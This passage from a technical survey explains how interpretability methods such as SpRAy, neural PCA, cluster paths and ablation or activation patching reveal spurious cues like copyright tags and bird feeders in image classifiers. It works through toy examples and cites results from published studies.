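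For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and its rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. The other two groups consisted of upright and wide photographs, respectively, with a copyright tag near the bottom. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and all of those came from the same online image collection. Nobody had noticed the tags while the dataset was becoming a standard benchmark.

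Neither the photographs nor the network's relevance maps split up like this. In both cases the largest jump came right after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. This is the study's best argument for weighting, because the tag covers so few pixels that it barely affects how similar two photographs are.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output stayed almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. They show these effects for only a few examples, but the broader evidence is that the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, and the network did not.

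The two groups with tags share one cue. They probably separate because relevance maps record position, and the tag lands in different places when upright and wide images are resized to the same grid.

It is less clear whether both classifiers used the hurdles. Both did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but the network's relevance maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose, rather than the hurdles, may have helped the network. Only the maps support this explanation, because the researchers did not edit out the hurdles as they had the tag.

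The researchers already knew about the tag from examining maps by hand, but SpRAy led them to a cue they had missed, this time in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. In many aeroplane pictures this added strips of plain blue sky, and SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane pictures with their relevance on those strips. Of five alternatives to this padding, random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most. Padding pictures of other objects with plain sky blue raised their aeroplane score. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves.

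### Larger collections and smaller groups

Someone still has to look at SpRAy's groups, which is a lot of work with a thousand classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy to automate more of the search and applied it to ImageNet and to collections of faces and skin lesions. It also used the groups as a starting point for making the networks less sensitive to the cues.

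They also explain why a cue like the tag is harder to find than a backdoor. One existing method for finding backdoors, Spectral Signature, looks at unweighted activations. It takes the direction $v$ along which the activations of a class vary most, and gives each picture $x$ an outlier score

$$\tau(x) = \big((a(x) - \bar a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a(x)$ is the picture's list of activations and $\bar a$ is the average for the class. Most backdoored pictures originally belonged to other classes. A car with a trigger and the label "horse" is still a car, so its activations differ greatly from those of real horses. A tagged horse is a real horse with a small addition, and it may not stand out at all.

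In April 2026, Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a much harder test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They needed to know which pictures contained a misleading cue, because most methods for correcting a network require those labels. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five tasks, each with a known cue. In four, they controlled how the cue was distributed over 1,000 pictures. In the two-sided version, 490 pictures of one class lacked the cue and 10 had it, with the numbers reversed in the other class. In the one-sided version, one class was split 250 to 250 and the other 490 to 10. In the fifth task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles from microscope images, the size of the follicle was a natural cue.

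SpRAy sorted each class into pictures with and without the cue, which makes four groups per task. The table gives the range of accuracy across those groups, meaning the share of pictures in a group that belonged there:

| Task | Misleading cue | Two-sided version | One-sided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 82–100% | 98–100% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20–99% | No usable groups |
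| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 73–100%, one class only | 65–100% |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Immature or growing follicle | Follicle size | 63–97% (natural distribution) | – |

The watermark result is the most surprising, since a watermark is so similar to the copyright tag. In the group with 20% accuracy, SpRAy had collected 30 pictures of unsmiling people who supposedly had a bold watermark, but only 6 of them did. The data contained 10 such pictures. However, the PASCAL tag in the horse class was either present or absent, and it appeared in a fifth of the pictures. Here every picture had a watermark, with an opacity anywhere from 0 to 1, and the smallest groups made up 2% of their class.

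Even these figures overstate how well the method would work in practice. Delzer and Bender got their groups by plotting the maps in two dimensions and drawing boundaries by hand, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. They also tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for. Someone searching for an unknown cue would have no way to tell which of the many plots was right. The clarity of the relevance maps also did not predict the quality of the groups. Some easily readable maps of faces gave poor groups, and some ugly maps of the squares gave excellent ones.

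Some of SpRAy's failures may be less serious than they look. On the blond task, it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender, and Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour had become associated with hair colour in their small sample. If the network did use the background, SpRAy found a real cue but got no credit for it, because the study measures how well the groups match a chosen cue, not how well they match the network's routes to its predictions. The failures still matter to someone who needs labels for the chosen cue. On the follicle task, one correction method raised the average accuracy across the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used SpRAy's labels.

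### Neural PCA and the bird feeder

Pixel relevance maps work poorly for cues that vary in position and for cues that overlap, such as a colour cast and a background texture. Computing relevance in a hidden layer avoids both problems if different units respond to different cues, so Delzer and Bender used hidden layers. They found brightness easiest to separate in a middle layer and the other cues easiest near the end of the network.

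In 2023, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, proposed a method that works in the last hidden layer, where the weighting is exact. Class-wise neural PCA first multiplies the activations $\phi(x)$ by the output weights of class $k$, unit by unit:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

It then applies PCA to these contributions for all training pictures of the class, which gives a set of perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ Each direction combines many units, and its effect on the score of picture $x$ is

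$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l \rangle \, \langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\ v_l \rangle$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average contribution vector of the class and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The second factor measures how far the picture lies from the average in that direction. The first is the amount by which the score changes per step. Together they split the score exactly:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \langle \mathbf{1}, \bar\psi_k \rangle + b_k$$

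Suppose the toy class has 50 horses without a tag, with contributions (2, 0, 0), and 50 with a tag, with contributions (2, 2, 0). The average is (2, 1, 0), and the contributions vary only along the tag direction, (0, 1, 0). Its $\alpha$ is −1 for the untagged horses and 1 for the tagged ones. The fixed part of the score is 3 − 1 = 2, and adding $\alpha$ gives the correct scores of 1 and 3.

The method is much worse at finding cues that replace the object. Suppose 50 pictures contain only a shape, (2, 0, 0), and 50 contain only a tag, (0, 2, 0). The two groups differ along the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, whose entries add up to zero, so $\alpha$ is zero for every picture. This happens because both groups get the same score, and $\alpha$ measures only differences in score. Position along the direction still separates the groups perfectly, but ranking pictures by $\alpha$ won't reveal this.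 Two cues in a real network will rarely produce exactly equal scores, but neural PCA still works best when a cue appears alongside the object and raises the score further.

Neuhaus and colleagues applied the method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. They chose an adversarially trained network, whose labels are harder to change with tiny alterations to a picture. This training also let them visualize a component by starting from a plain grey image and changing the pixels, within a set limit, to raise $\alpha$ as much as possible. The resulting images showed recognizable objects, whereas an ordinary network tends to produce meaningless noise. For one component of "hummingbird", the image showed a bird feeder with no bird.

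They computed such an image for the 128 components with the most variation in each class, and kept the ten images that the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A person then looked at each image alongside the five training pictures where its component was strongest, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 classes.

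Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the label when the object is absent, and they looked for real photographs that showed this. They sorted the 9 million pictures in another collection, OpenImages, by $\alpha$, then searched the top of the list for pictures without the object that four different networks still assigned to the class. They found between 77 and 179 such pictures for each of the four classes they examined most closely. The networks labeled graffiti without a train "freight car", plants "koala" and jets of water "fireboat". They labeled bird feeders "hummingbird", even when there was a bee on the feeder and "bee" was one of the available labels.

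These are unedited photographs, so a crudely pasted patch can't explain the labels, and three of the four networks were not used to find the components. This suggests that the problem comes from the training pictures. A feeder was fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures and partly visible in another 15%. The name "bird feeder" may be too narrow, though, because many of the photographs found using the hummingbird component showed red flowers, which parts of a feeder imitate.

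The researchers found these pictures by searching for mistakes, so the pictures don't show how often the cue alone triggers the label. For each of three classes, they also collected ten pictures without using the network or the components to select them. The adversarially trained network labelled 6 of 10 bird feeders "hummingbird", 8 of 10 canal scenes "gondola" and 7 of 10 American flags "flagpole". When the researchers subtracted the positive part of $\alpha$ for the spurious components from the class score, the mistakes fell to 3, 4 and 0. The samples are tiny, but the drop links the mistakes to the components themselves, which sorting pictures could not do.

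For broader comparisons they built Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, all showing the cue without the object. They measured the chance that a network assigns the class a higher probability for a picture of the object than for one of these. A network that ignored the cue should score close to 1. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, and the best network trained only on the standard ImageNet data reached 0.882. Some networks trained on larger collections exceeded 0.92. A network with a high score can still mislabel many of these pictures, because the score only compares probabilities. One strong network scored 0.93 for "quill" but assigned that label to more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill.

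### The tench and the choice of what to inspect

One of the 100 classes is the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for photos. *Spurious Features Everywhere* lists it among 46 classes for which an earlier search, *Salient ImageNet* by Singla and Feizi (2021), reported no spurious feature. Both papers multiplied activations by output weights and used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but *Salient ImageNet* ranked single units by their average contribution to the class and had people examine the top five.

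Ranking units by their average contribution to the class score favours features that appear in every picture. Suppose that five units respond to parts of a hummingbird and each contribute 1 to the score in every picture, while a feeder unit contributes 4 in 15% of them. The feeder unit's average is 0.6, so it ranks sixth, and someone inspecting only the top five would miss it. Its variance is $4^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 \approx 2.0$, while the bird units have zero variance, so PCA finds it first. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to Singla and Feizi's own network, the top five hummingbird units showed similar pictures and did not reveal the feeder.

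The top units often duplicate each other. For "badger", three of the top five units responded most strongly to the same five pictures. For "groom", four of them showed much the same thing, but the judges voted that three were spurious and one was part of the object. Components found by PCA overlap less because they have to be perpendicular.

This explains the hummingbird better than the tench. The obvious candidate for the tench's spurious feature is the angler, and anglers appear in so many of the pictures that their average contribution should also be high. Other differences between the searches could be responsible. Neuhaus and colleagues used a different network for their main search, looked at ten candidates per class instead of five, and could also consult the generated images. *Salient ImageNet* reported nearly twice as many spurious features as they did, 630 in 357 classes, but it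 used a looser standard. Five people decided by majority vote, mainly on whether a unit's activation lay outside the object. A feature could pass that test without being able to trigger the label by itself.

CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2022, reverses the order of the steps. It takes small crops from pictures of a class and breaks their unweighted activations into a few parts that add up to approximately the original. It then estimates how much each part matters by varying its amount and recording how the class score changes. In the toy classifier, it could well find grass as a part, but would rank it last because changing the amount of grass wouldn't affect the score. CRAFT avoids the problem with gradients in the example of the horse's head and legs because it makes large changes and can change several parts at once. However, it may not find a part for a weak but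 decisive cue if stronger, irrelevant features use up the limited number of parts.

### Typical and untypical reasons for a label

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) assign pictures to groups in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, whereas neural PCA only produces a list of directions. Their method, called prototypical concept-based explanations, runs relevance propagation backwards from the class score, as SpRAy does, but records the relevance of each channel in a hidden layer. This gives each picture a relevance vector with one number per channel. In the toy classifier, an untagged horse has the vector (1, 0, 0), because the shape unit receives the whole score of 1. A tag without a horse has (0, 1, 0). A tagged horse scores 3, which the two units share equally, so its vector is (1.5, 1.5, 0).

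They then fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class. This describes the class as a sum of $M$ bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(r) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m \, \mathcal{N}(r;\ \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

Each cloud has a centre $\mu_m$, a spread $\Sigma_m$ and a share $\pi_m$ of the pictures. The centre is a prototype, a typical combination of reasons for the label, and the pictures nearest to it show what it represents. In the toy example, three clouds would capture the three vectors. Unlike k-means, a mixture can give the clouds different sizes and shapes, and it can split a borderline picture between two of them. It also gives each new picture a probability density, which is low for a picture that lies far from every cloud and so gets its label for unusual reasons. Someone can check a doubtful prediction by comparing it with the nearest prototype to see which channels differ.

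We still have to choose the number of clouds, as with k-means. If the relevance vectors of a class form one long curved band, several clouds will fit it better than one, and each will get its own prototype even though there are no separate routes. The spread $\Sigma_m$ is also hard to estimate, because it has about 2.1 million distinct entries for 2,048 channels, while ImageNet has at most 1,300 training pictures per class. The fit therefore depends heavily on simplifying assumptions about the shape of the clouds.

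Relevance in the last hidden layer, like the activations themselves, does not show what activated a unit, such as a horse's legs or its saddle. Relevance in an earlier layer might show this, but the weighting there is only approximate, and pictures that differ in an early layer may affect the score through the same later units.

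## Following images through the network as sequences of clusters

Clustering one hidden layer groups images by a single stage of the computation. To follow images through several stages, a researcher can cluster each layer's activations separately, number the clusters, and write each image as its sequence of cluster numbers. An image that falls into cluster 2 in one layer, cluster 5 in the next and cluster 1 in the last has the path 2→5→1. Counting how many images of a class share each path ranks the candidate routes from most to least common. Two horse pictures might fall into the same cluster in the last hidden layer but into different ones earlier, because legs activated the shape unit in one picture and a saddle activated it in the other.

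*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes an image's activations in successive layers as a trajectory. An image's neighbours come from many classes in the first layers but mostly from its own class by the last. The image's sequence of cluster numbers is a rough record of this trajectory.

### Earlier ways of linking clusters

*TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) clusters units before it clusters images. It sorts a layer's units into groups, called factors, so that units in the same factor have similar distributions of activations over the training data. It then clusters the images separately within each factor, which gives every image one cluster number per factor, and trains a decision tree to imitate the network from these numbers. On small regions of outdoor photographs in seven categories, the paper reports accuracies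 of 96% and 94%, apparently for the network and the tree. The sequences run across groups of units rather than through the layers. If many units respond to grass, they should end up in one factor, where their variation can't obscure the difference between shape and tag, as it could if the whole layer were clustered at once.

In *Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows* (2020), Halnaut, Giot and colleagues followed images from layer to layer. They computed the relevance of every unit for each image, clustered the images in every layer by these relevance patterns, and drew bands between clusters that share images. In a network for handwritten digits, ones and sevens formed their own clusters early, while fours and nines separated later. They wanted to see when the network tells classes apart, rather than how a single class divides.

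In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) replaced hard clusters with a Gaussian mixture in each layer and estimated the probability that an image moves from one cluster to another. For a network without convolutions, they could compute an image's most probable path through the clusters. A photograph of a car whose rear resembled the front of a truck entered a truck cluster partway through the network and stayed in truck clusters until the end.

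Their convolutional networks needed a different treatment, because one position in an image may show a leaf and another a fence. They clustered the activations at each position and called the clusters visual words. To explain a word $s$, they looked at the region of the previous modelled layer that feeds it, and gave each word $t$ in that region the score

$$S(t) = Q_t \,\log \frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)}$$

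where $Q_t$ is the number of times $t$ appears in the region, $P(t \mid s)$ is how common it is in regions that feed $s$, and $P(t)$ is how common it is overall. For "pineapple", the top words showed the leafy head, the body and a rough texture with a round edge. The head led back to vegetation, and from there to green textures and diagonal lines. These are probably parts of one route, since most pineapples have both a head and a body. The score also measures only how often words occur together. Grass would get a high score for a word that shows horses' legs if horses usually stand on grass, even if the network gave grass no weight in detecting legs.

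*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) is the method closest to simple path counting. It applies k-means to each layer and counts the images that fall into cluster $a$ in one layer and cluster $b$ in the next. A Sankey diagram shows these counts as the widths of bands. In a network for handwritten digits, four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros, with 22% to 27% on each. The paths passed through four clusters that corresponded to different writing styles in a convolutional layer, then met in one cluster in the next layer.

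These four paths may not be separate routes to "zero". İrsoy and Alpaydın used 30 clusters in the convolutional layer, three for each of the ten digits, and found two or three main paths for most digits. K-means would produce about that many even if the activations for each digit formed one continuous cloud. İrsoy and Alpaydın recommend starting with many clusters, because too few would force different activations together. Using many makes it less likely that a path combines different routes, but more likely that two paths are really the same route.

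They also trained a network to predict 40 attributes of celebrity faces. The label "rosy cheeks" came mainly from two clusters, which differed in hair colour. The network may not be using hair colour to decide whether cheeks are rosy, because the same hidden layer also feeds the outputs for hair colour and so has to represent it whatever the cheeks look like. This is an example, in a real network, of the problem illustrated by the grass unit. The diagrams are more obviously useful for spotting odd images, such as the 0.14% of zeros that passed through a cluster consisting mostly of sixes. They are still used, and *LatentFlow* (2026) applies them to networks that process molecules.

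### The Cluster Paths algorithm and its four measures

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, turned path counting into a method with explicit measures of quality. They run the training images through the network, record the activations $A^{(l)}$ in each chosen layer $l$, and use k-means to find $K_l$ cluster centres $C_k^{(l)}$. A new image $x$ gets the number of the nearest centre in every layer:

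$$c^{(l)}(x) = \arg\min_k \big\lVert A^{(l)}(x) - C_k^{(l)} \big\rVert^2, \qquad \gamma(x) = \big(c^{(1)}(x), \dots, c^{(L)}(x)\big)$$

The method needs few computing resources because it only has to store the cluster centres. Clustering 10,000 faces took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Its central assumption is that if two images have the same path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts.

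Kroeger and Bindschaedler skip the early convolutional layers, which they regard as general feature extractors. They start at the first hidden layer whose activations are associated with class differences and include all later fully connected layers, including the class scores. In large networks, they use every $n$th layer instead.

Path complexity is the number of possible paths:

$$\Omega = \prod_{l=1}^{L} K_l$$

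Four layers with five clusters each allow 625 paths. Doubling the clusters in one layer doubles the total, so finer clustering soon produces more paths than a person can inspect.

Weighted purity measures how well paths match the classes. If $n_\gamma$ images follow path $\gamma$ and $n_{\gamma,j}$ of them belong to class $j$, then

$$\text{purity}(\gamma) = \frac{\max_j n_{\gamma,j}}{n_\gamma}, \qquad \text{weighted purity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_\gamma n_\gamma \,\text{purity}(\gamma)$$

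High purity is easy to get with many small clusters. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, clustered 200 images in each layer of a vision transformer, and purity stayed above 0.95 throughout. In the early layers, purity was high because there were about 199 clusters, nearly one per image.

Path agreement measures how stable paths are when someone alters the images slightly. If $d(P_i, P'_i)$ is the number of layers in which the original and altered versions of image $i$ fall into different clusters, then

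$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - \frac{d(P_i, P'_i)}{L}\right)$$

An image that changes cluster in one of four layers has an agreement of 0.75.

Decision-alignment faithfulness measures how well someone could predict the network's label from the path alone. Kroeger and Bindschaedler train a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, on the paths of 80% of the images and keep the rest for testing. With $f(x)$ for the network's label, $g$ for the random forest and $m$ test images, the measure is

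$$\text{DAF} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[g(\gamma(x_i)) = f(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels agree and 0 otherwise. They also use this measure to choose the number of clusters, taking the smallest number beyond which faithfulness stops improving much. The final faithfulness is therefore partly a result of the selection.

### Red patches for cats and blue patches for dogs

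Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a known cue in small photographs of cats and dogs to check whether paths would reveal it. Cat pictures got a red patch and dog pictures a blue one with 90% probability, at a random position. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures had an accuracy of 96.5% on test pictures with the same link between colour and animal, and 54% when they randomised the colours, so the network depended almost entirely on the patch.

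They clustered 10,000 training pictures in four layers, with two clusters in each of the three hidden layers and three clusters for the class scores. Of the 24 possible paths, three contained all but three of the pictures:

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue in 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red in 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed, 80 to 90 of each colour |

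The small entries are the most informative. The blue path includes 52 cats but only two red patches, so at least 50 cats with blue patches ended up among the dogs. An image's path therefore depends on its patch even when the animal conflicts with it. Someone looking through these groups without knowing about the patches would surely notice the patches.

Following the pictures through several layers added very little, however. In all three paths, the last number determines the other three. The red path and the mixed path share every hidden cluster and differ only in the class scores, which are the network's output. The hidden layers therefore put 5,419 pictures on a single path, including cats with red patches and dogs with green ones. The network may still have processed these pictures differently, because two clusters per layer can't separate three kinds of picture. It may also have made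 weak use of the animals themselves, since its accuracy of 54% was slightly better than random, but the paths can't show this.

Weighted purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when the colours became random. Kroeger and Bindschaedler treat this as evidence that the paths capture the cue, but both values are close to the network's corresponding accuracies. If the paths group pictures by colour, and colour no longer goes with the animal, each path must contain roughly equal numbers of cats and dogs. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence because it came from changing the patches. Maps of how sensitive the score is to each pixel are consistent with it, since nearly all the sensitivity for red and blue patches lay inside the square.

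### Hair colour, ImageNet and unfamiliar images

The next network sorted celebrity faces into bald and four hair colours. With five clusters in each of four layers, 10,000 training images followed 131 of the 625 possible paths, and the 40 most common paths covered 93% of the images. Faithfulness depended on which layers the random forest could use:

| Layers in the path | Clusters for the class scores | Faithfulness |
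|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers only | – | 78% |
| Class scores only | 5 | 71% |
| All four | 5 | 81% |
| All four | 10 | 88% |
| All four | 15 | 90% |

The 78% result is the most interesting because it doesn't use the output. The rise from 81% to 90% came entirely from dividing the class scores more finely. Those scores determine the label exactly, so the random forest was mostly recovering information that k-means had discarded.

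Two paths to "blond", 4→0→0→2 and 3→0→0→2, bear most directly on whether a class has separate routes. They differ only in the first clustered layer. One contained mostly women with dark blond hair against warm, earthy backgrounds, and some brown-haired people whom the network wrongly called blond. The other contained platinum blond people against black or white backgrounds, with no mistakes among the images shown. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest that background colour and gender caused the mistakes, but they did not change the backgrounds to check. The first clustered layer has 4,096 activations spread over the whole image, so a large background could dominate the distances there without affecting the label.

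Their comparison with CRAFT partly supports the suggestion. Among the parts that affect the "blond" score, CRAFT ranked warm orange hues second, after hair highlights. The background is therefore worth testing, but warm hues can also come from the hair.

Paths changed more than labels did when the researchers altered the images. With moderate random noise, path agreement fell to 90%, while 93% of the images kept their label. Shifting images by up to 5% and rescaling them by up to 10% reduced agreement to 78%, while 92% of the labels stayed the same. Kroeger and Bindschaedler propose using a drop in path agreement as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable. But an image near the boundary between two clusters can switch clusters after a tiny change in its activations, so a different path doesn't necessarily mean that the network's computation has changed.

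They also applied the method to ViT-Base, a vision transformer, using 150,000 ImageNet images, with 20 clusters in each of three blocks and 100 for the class scores. Only 28,712 of the 800,000 possible paths (3.6%) occurred, which they interpret as a sign that the network concentrates on a few routes. However, 150,000 images can follow at most 150,000 paths, and each path that occurred had only about five images on average. The 1,000 most common paths covered less than half of the images. Most paths also can't belong to a single label, because there are only 100 final clusters for 1,000 classes. Finding the routes to one label would require clustering that class separately, and this sample has only about 150 images per class.

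To name the clusters, they showed a language model groups of images whose paths differed in a single layer. It suggested names such as "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones" for the first block, and distinguished clear skies from cloudy ones for a later block. These names helpfully summarize what the images look like, but the language model had no information about what the classifier used.

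The strongest results are for detecting images unlike the training data, such as house numbers shown to a face classifier. Kroeger and Bindschaedler flag an image as unfamiliar if its path is rare or its activations are unusual. Averaged over seven kinds of unfamiliar image, the AUC was 0.97 for each of three classifiers, compared with 0.94, 0.96 and 0.79 for the best other method on each. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 6% or 7% of unfamiliar ones, while the best other methods accepted between 21% and 65%.

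Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because they chose the number of clusters using a collection of random images that was also one of the seven test collections. More importantly, the detector's paths are built differently from those in the other experiments. Before clustering, the detector reduces a layer's activations to six numbers: the maximum, mean, variance, skewness, minimum and overall length. None of these numbers indicates which units were active. In the toy horse classifier, a shape picture with activations (1, 0, 0) and a tag picture with (0, 1, 0) have the same six numbers. So even if the detector works very well, its success is not evidence that paths reveal routes through the network.

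### Predicting the label without finding the route

Faithfulness in *Cluster Paths* means that a second model can predict the network's label from the path. This is a correlation, like the success of a probe. Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that the paths offer no causal guarantees and write that they "complement rather than replace circuit analysis". That is the right way to read their results, although they sometimes make the causal claim that a path shows what drove a decision.

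A path can also predict the label simply because it contains the label. Replacing each path with the label that the network gave would make faithfulness 100% but show nothing about how the network chose that label. Paths that include the class scores come close to this, and late hidden layers have a milder form of the same problem. For each class, Athreya and Rosen found the cluster that held the most of its images, then measured the share of all images that lay in these clusters. This share stayed around 0.05, the lowest possible value, through the early and middle layers of their vision transformer, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11, the last layer. Clusters of single positions may be less affected, since Konforti and colleagues found that these still mixed classes near the end of a convolutional network.

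Even perfect faithfulness is compatible with missing the routes completely. Take the toy classifier with strong grass activations again. Suppose there are 25 pictures of each of six kinds, and k-means makes two clusters in the hidden layer and two for the score:

| Picture | Activations | Score | Path | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0→1 | horse |
| Tag | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0→1 | horse |
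| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0→0 | not horse |
| Shape and grass | (1, 0, 5) | 1 | 1→1 | horse |
| Tag and grass | (0, 1, 5) | 1 | 1→1 | horse |
| Grass only | (0, 0, 5) | −1 | 1→0 | not horse |

K-means again splits the hidden activations by grass, so the two real routes share both paths to "horse". The random forest still predicts all the labels correctly, because the last number identifies them. With only the hidden cluster, it would be right for two thirds of the pictures, no better than always answering "horse". A result such as the 78% for hair colour therefore needs to be compared with the share of pictures with the most common label.

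With three clusters in the hidden layer, the two routes would separate if we clustered the contributions to the score instead, as Halnaut and colleagues did approximately with relevance. But faithfulness would still be 100%, so this measure would not reflect any improvement in the paths.

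## Interventions that test whether a route drives the prediction

Clusters, relevance maps and cluster paths can suggest a route, but testing whether the network uses it requires intervening on either the image or the activations.

To intervene on the activations, a researcher takes a set of units $S$ in one layer and replaces the activations $h_S$ with other values $v$. The earlier layers and the other units in that layer keep the activations they had for picture $x$, and the later layers recompute theirs. This gives a new score,

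$$f(x;\ h_S \leftarrow v)$$

The methods differ mainly in where $v$ comes from. The table shows the result of applying each method to the tag unit of the toy horse classifier. The input picture has a tag and no visible horse, and it normally scores 1. One in four reference pictures has a tag.

| Intervention | New activation of the tag unit | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1 |
| Mean ablation | 0.25, the average over the reference pictures | −0.5 |
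| Resample ablation | The value from a random reference picture | −1 three times in four, otherwise 1 |
| Activation patching | The value from a picture that the researcher chose, here one without a tag | −1 |
| Editing the image | Whatever the network computes once someone has erased the tag | −1 |

Editing the image holds only the weights and the untouched pixels fixed, so any activation can change. It shows that the tag matters but not which units carry its effect. Patching can fill this gap. The researcher runs the network on the edited picture, records the tag unit's activation, and inserts only that value into a run on the original picture. If the score falls as far as it did after the edit, this one unit can account for the tag's whole effect. If it falls less, the tag also acts through other units. (Researchers can also patch a single connection between two units.)

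### Activations that the network never produces

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value when ablating a unit. Suppose we added a unit to the toy classifier with activation 1 for every picture and weight 2, and changed the classifier's constant from −1 to −3. All its scores would stay the same. But setting the new unit to zero would lower the score of an untagged horse from 1 to −1, even though the unit carries no information about the picture. Mean and resample ablation would replace the unit's activation of 1 with another 1 and correctly show no effect.

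Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of units like this in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other questions had almost no effect, because those activations hardly varied from question to question. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital.

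Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can damage a model's prediction. The replacement can delete information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation, so most of the damage measured by these usual methods was spoofing.

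Zero is probably a less strange value in image classifiers, where many units are off for many pictures. But a combination of activations can be abnormal even if each one is normal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class whose pictures fill a circle of radius 1 when we plot the activations of two units. If we take the first unit's activation from a picture at (1, 0) and patch it into a picture at (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

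An intervention that puts the network in a state no real picture produces can switch on units that are otherwise silent. Suppose that a horse's head and legs always appear together, and that a later unit computes max(0, head − legs) and has a large negative weight in the horse score. This later unit is off for every real picture. Zeroing the legs unit turns it on, the picture loses its label, and the researcher concludes that the network recognizes horses by their legs. A normally silent unit can also make an intervention look successful. In a small worked example, Grant and colleagues shift two inputs of one class towards another class, and both change label as intended, but one changes entirely because of a unit that is off for all the natural inputs.

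How often this happens in practice is still uncertain. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted silent pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions depended on those pathways. Checking that the altered activations lay close to normal ones, an obvious safeguard, was worse than guessing at identifying these interventions on one of the two tasks (AUC 0.21 to 0.46). Liu and Chen then tested whether, in unmodified models, the answer depended on later units outside their normal range. This was true of at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models, but of about 30% on one task in Qwen2.5-7B, when an algorithm had searched for a direction that changed the answer while avoiding the model's main ones. The low figures are reassuring about simple patching, but the test is less reliable when individually normal activations combine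 in unusual ways.

Editing the picture avoids part of this problem, because the network computes all the activations itself and they remain consistent with each other. The edited picture can still be unnatural. A grey box over the tag adds an object with sharp edges and may also hide some grass.

### When a failed ablation proves little

A set of units is necessary for a picture's label if ablating the set changes the label. It is sufficient if the label survives when the researcher ablates all the other units in the layer. Zeroing units in the toy classifier gives these scores:

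| Picture | Intact | Tag zeroed | Shape zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tag only | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape and tag | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

For the picture with only a tag, the tag unit is both necessary and sufficient. For the tagged horse, it is sufficient but not necessary, because the picture keeps its label if either the tag unit or the shape unit is removed and loses it only if both are. Someone who checked only the label after removing the tag unit would conclude that it had no effect, although it contributed as much to the score as the shape unit did.

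Looking at the score instead of the label solves this case, but it does not always help. In the earlier example, either a horse's head or its legs could fully activate the shape unit, so zeroing only one leaves the score unchanged, but zeroing both removes the label.

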